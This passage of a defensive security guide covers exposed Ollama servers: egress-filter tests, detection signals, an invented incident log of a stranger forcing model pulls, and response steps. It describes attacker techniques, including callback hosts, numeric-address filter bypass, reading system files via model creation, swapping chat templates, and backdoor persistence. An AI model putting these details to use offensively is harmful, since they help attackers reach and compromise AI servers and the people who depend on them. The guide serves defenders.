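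Before testing the real server, the tester should send the same request to a spare Ollama installation outside the filtered network. If the listener records a connection, the request and the listener both work.

### The acceptance test

For each test, the tester compares the API's response, the DNS log, the firewall log and the listener's log. The tester has to send most of the pull requests straight to Ollama from the server itself, because the login proxy would refuse them and leave the firewall untested.

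| Test | Sent from | Expected result | Meaning of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the models without logging in | Outside network | No model list | Strangers can reach the API |
| Pull from the listener as an ordinary user | User's computer, through the proxy | The proxy refuses, and Ollama's log shows no pull | Anyone who can chat can order a download |
| Pull from the listener by host name, over HTTP and then HTTPS | The server | A blocked lookup or connection in the logs, and nothing at the listener or its name server | If only a lookup arrives, DNS gets out. If a connection arrives, the server can phone home |
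| Pull from the listener by numeric address | The server | A blocked connection in the firewall log | The filter checks only names |
| Pull from a second listener on the internal network | The server | A blocked connection in the firewall log | A caller or a registry's redirect can reach internal machines |
| Push a small, harmless model to the listener | The server | A blocked lookup or connection | The rules for pull don't cover push |
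| Send a chat request with a picture address on the listener, if the server accepts them | User's computer | No connection, or one only from the machine meant to fetch pictures | Callers can choose a destination through chat |
| Pull an approved model from the mirror, with the mirror's rule switched on | The server | Success | The rules block too much, or Ollama isn't working |

Cornelißen suggests running the first test from a phone hotspot without a VPN. A reply that contains "models" means the API is open, even if the list is empty. A timeout doesn't prove it is closed, because strangers may still get in over IPv6, on another port, or through a proxy or tunnel. Cornelißen also reminds operators to look for rented servers that somebody set up "just for testing".

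If the server can't look up outside names, the tests that use a host name never reach the firewall. The numeric test still tests the firewall over IPv4. For IPv6, the tester can temporarily add a name for the listener's address to the server's hosts file.

### Failures that look like a working block

Nothing reaches the listener if the filter works, but a faulty test gives the same result. So a test should count as passed only if a log shows that the proxy, DNS service or firewall refused the request.

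Ollama usually returns a 400 error for a malformed request, and the server never attempts a connection. A reference with too few parts, such as "t1.listener.example/none", is harder to notice. Ollama would look for it on its own registry, so the tester would get an error and see nothing at the listener, even if the server could have reached it.

If the listener has no model to offer, the pull fails with a manifest error, and a tester who reads only the API's response may report a successful block. But the server had to reach the listener to get that answer, so the filter has failed. Before testing a push, the tester needs a model on the server, because Ollama can otherwise return an error without connecting to anything. The tester can copy a small model to a name that begins with the listener's address, push it, and delete the copy afterwards.

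If the listener is down, the server gets "connection refused" or a timeout, the same errors it gets when a firewall rejects or drops the connection. The firewall log shows whether the firewall allowed the connection. If it did, the route is open and an attacker's listener would have received the connection.

### Signals and false alarms

The table ranks evidence that an attack made any progress, from weakest to strongest. A URL in the name field and the "insecure" option rank about equally because both show only what someone requested.

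| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | Legitimate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull or push with a URL in the name field | Somebody asked for an outside connection | Hosts written without "http://", and addresses in create or chat requests | A private registry, or a model from Hugging Face |
| The "insecure" option | The caller accepted an unencrypted or unverified connection | Pulls over HTTPS with a valid certificate | A developer's registry or a local cache without a proper certificate |
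| A denied outbound connection | The server or another program tried to connect | Lookups through the DNS service, and connections to approved hosts | Telemetry, updates, or a missing rule for a start-up download |
| An allowed connection to an unknown host | A program reached that host | An attacker's account on an approved host | Storage redirects, renamed download hosts, or pictures in chat requests |
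| An unexplained entry in the model list | A management call succeeded | Failed pulls, deleted entries and changes to existing models | A colleague's download, copy or renamed model |

Ollama's request log normally shows only the caller, path and status, so the operator usually needs a proxy that records request bodies to see the model name. A detection rule should check both the "model" and "name" fields for any host outside the approved list, with or without the "http://" prefix.

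If administrators pull models only from the server itself, a simpler rule that works better is to alert on every pull, push, create, copy or delete request that arrives over the network. Ransomfeed reports that Rapid7 also recommends monitoring both calls that change the server and spending on cloud models.

An allowed connection to an unfamiliar host is often an ordinary download that Ollama's registry has redirected to its storage host. That host belongs to Cloudflare, according to *How to Troubleshoot Slow `ollama pull` Model Downloads*, so someone who knows only registry.ollama.ai could mistake the connection for an attack. The operator should check whether an administrator started a pull then, and shouldn't approve every Cloudflare address to silence the alert, because attackers can rent storage there too.

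Cornelißen treats an entry in the model list as suspicious if it contains an IP address, a tunnel domain, ttl.sh or the server's own address, or if its name includes "beacon", "verify", "probe" or "pwn". Lenhard reports that visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried about 40 times to build a model from a system file, such as the Linux password file, and that the names they chose included "probe_read". A similar entry on a real server may be left over from an attempt to read passwords, though it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

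Checking for new model names will miss changes to a familiar model, such as the rewritten chat template that Cross describes in the NemoClaw attack. Lenhard also saw visitors try to swap the model behind an existing service, which could let them alter an agent's commands and compromise users' computers. Operators should save each model's digest when they approve it and regularly check the whole list against the saved digests. Nobody should run an unknown model or visit an address in its name to find out what it does.

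### Why lists of attackers go out of date

GreyNoise and Zenity Labs published source addresses to block, but blocking the addresses GreyNoise listed in January would have stopped none of the requests Zenity recorded in the spring. Attackers can rent a new server in minutes, and a Tor user can easily switch to a different exit node.

The callback domains lasted longer. Zenity Labs listed three domain endings (oast.pro, oast.site and oast.me), all of which were already among the seven that GreyNoise had listed. An attacker can still avoid them by registering a new domain.

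A tool's fingerprint can stay the same when an attacker changes address, but the attacker can alter it by changing how the tool formats its requests. The fingerprint can also match a defender's own scan with the same tool. GreyNoise published two further fingerprints that describe the sender's system. One matches Ubuntu running inside Windows and the other matches connections through a VPN or tunnel, so blocking either would also affect innocent users.

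Browser labels are even weaker, because the sender can write anything in them. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that pretended to be those companies' web crawlers while looking for leaked credentials.

These lists are still useful for searching old logs, where a match can show that a known campaign reached the server. They add little protection against attackers if the server already requires a login and blocks outbound connections by default.

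### A worked incident

This log is invented. A company's Ollama server, 10.30.0.8, runs version 0.34.2. A configuration mistake lets strangers through its login proxy. The firewall blocks outgoing HTTP but allows HTTPS to any address.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Proxy | 198.51.100.23 calls /api/pull for "http://k7f2.callback.example/check/a1", with "insecure" on. Status 200 |
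| 02:14:07 | DNS | 10.30.0.8 asks for k7f2.callback.example. Answer: 192.0.2.44 |
| 02:14:08 | Firewall | 10.30.0.8 to 192.0.2.44, port 80. Denied |
| 02:31:40 | Proxy | 198.51.100.23 calls /api/pull for "203.0.113.50/lab/tiny", with "insecure" on. Status 200 |
| 02:31:41 | Firewall | 10.30.0.8 to 203.0.113.50, port 443. Allowed, 412 MB received |
| 02:33:02 | Proxy | 198.51.100.23 calls /api/generate with "203.0.113.50/lab/tiny". Status 200, 18 KB returned |
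| 09:00:00 | Model list | "203.0.113.50/lab/tiny:latest", 411 MB. Its digest matches no other model |

**Was the server asked?** Yes, twice. Both pulls have status 200, but that doesn't mean either succeeded, because the caller left streaming on.

The firewall blocked the first connection attempt. The attacker probably still received a callback through DNS, because the DNS service answered a lookup for a name that looks unique to this server. The second attempt used a numeric address and HTTPS, and it got through.

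The server downloaded a model. The amount of data it received fits the size of the new entry, and the unmatched digest makes a local copy very unlikely.

**Someone almost certainly ran the model.** Status 200 alone wouldn't prove it, because an error can follow in the same reply, but an error message would be far shorter than 18 KB. The "ollama ps" command shows nothing at 09:00, but that doesn't mean the model went unused, because Ollama normally unloads an idle model after five minutes. According to Ollama's instructions on pkg.go.dev, "ollama ps" lists the models loaded at that moment, while "ollama list" shows those stored on the machine.

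Version 0.34.2 is older than the fix for CVE-2026-103663, so the registry could have placed a program file outside the model folder during the pull. Ollama would load that file at its next restart. Running the model doesn't mean that the attacker ran a program on the server, but staff can't rule out a planted file from the log, so they should treat the server as compromised and avoid restarting it.

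### The order of response

Cornelißen first advises checking whether a colleague created the suspicious entry. If nobody can explain it, Rapid7's advice is to treat the server as compromised. Cornelißen's order of work, with some additions for forced pulls, is:

1. **Isolate the server and preserve evidence.** Disconnect it from the network but leave it running, and turn off automatic restarts. Save the model list, logs, memory and, if possible, a copy of the disk before deleting anything.
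2. **Replace credentials.** Do this from a clean device, for every password, token and key in environment variables, service settings or other files the server could read. Don't put the new ones on the old server.
3. **Check the Ollama account.** If the server was signed in, revoke its key and look for usage that nobody recognises.
4. **Rebuild.** Install a current version on a clean machine and review the old configuration before reusing any of it. Pull the models again from an approved source.
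5. **Check connected systems.** Look for unusual logins and requests on every machine or service that the server could reach.

Deleting the strange model isn't enough, because the attacker may have installed other malware too. Rogue Authority analysed a backdoor that can act as a hostile registry and that sets up five ways to restart itself on an infected machine. These include a system service that ignores the normal stop command and a line added to every Python script in the user's home folder. The backdoor may also hide a copy of itself in that folder, so moving the folder to a new machine could carry over both the program and the line that starts it. Rogue Authority doesn't report finding this backdoor on the Ollama servers that received the mining library.

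A clean result from an automated scan doesn't prove that a file is safe either. The same backdoor scored only 1 out of 10 in a public sandbox, which runs suspicious files and watches what they do, because the backdoor quits unless someone starts it with a list of programs to protect.

Connected systems can hold more valuable data than the model server. Cornelißen reports that 28% of the open servers in Rapid7's scan also had embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers are linked to collections of internal documents. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, a Microsoft report (Gund and Maniath, 2026), describes attackers stealing credentials and setting up ways to keep their access in attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. If personal data may be involved, the data protection officer should join the investigation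 at once. Where EU law requires a report, the deadline is generally 72 hours after the organisation learns of the breach.

How much of this work is necessary depends on the finding:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The proxy refused the request, and no other record shows activity | Keep the log entry and continue normal monitoring |
| Ollama acted on the request, but the firewall stopped the connection | Close the route to the API, save the logs, look for other calls by strangers and compare every model's digest |
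| The server connected, but no model appears in the list | Isolate it, preserve evidence and replace its registry key. Replace its other credentials and rebuild it unless the records rule out a planted file or a deleted model |
| The server downloaded a model, or the list has an unexplained entry | Follow all five steps |
| Somebody ran the model | Follow all five steps and check every computer and agent that used its answers |

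The last finding matters because some hostile models, such as the Mir2k models in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), do nothing until someone uses them. In the invented incident, the proxy's log shows that only the attacker used the model, so the model wouldn't give staff a reason to search users' computers.

Rapid7's advice is sensible, although it goes further than the evidence proves. An unexplained entry might be a researcher's marker, and the scan didn't establish that anyone had successfully exploited a flaw or stolen data. But a server that let a researcher add a model was also open to everyone else, including anyone who then deleted their traces.

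Rebuilding after a refused request would be pointless, because the control worked. A public proxy will probably see many such attempts, since Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours. The operator should confirm that the refusal came from the proxy, that the server made no lookup or connection at that time, and that the model list hasn't changed. If the firewall denied a connection caused by a stranger's pull, the operator should investigate further, because the stranger had already got past the login and could have called other functions that need no outbound connection.
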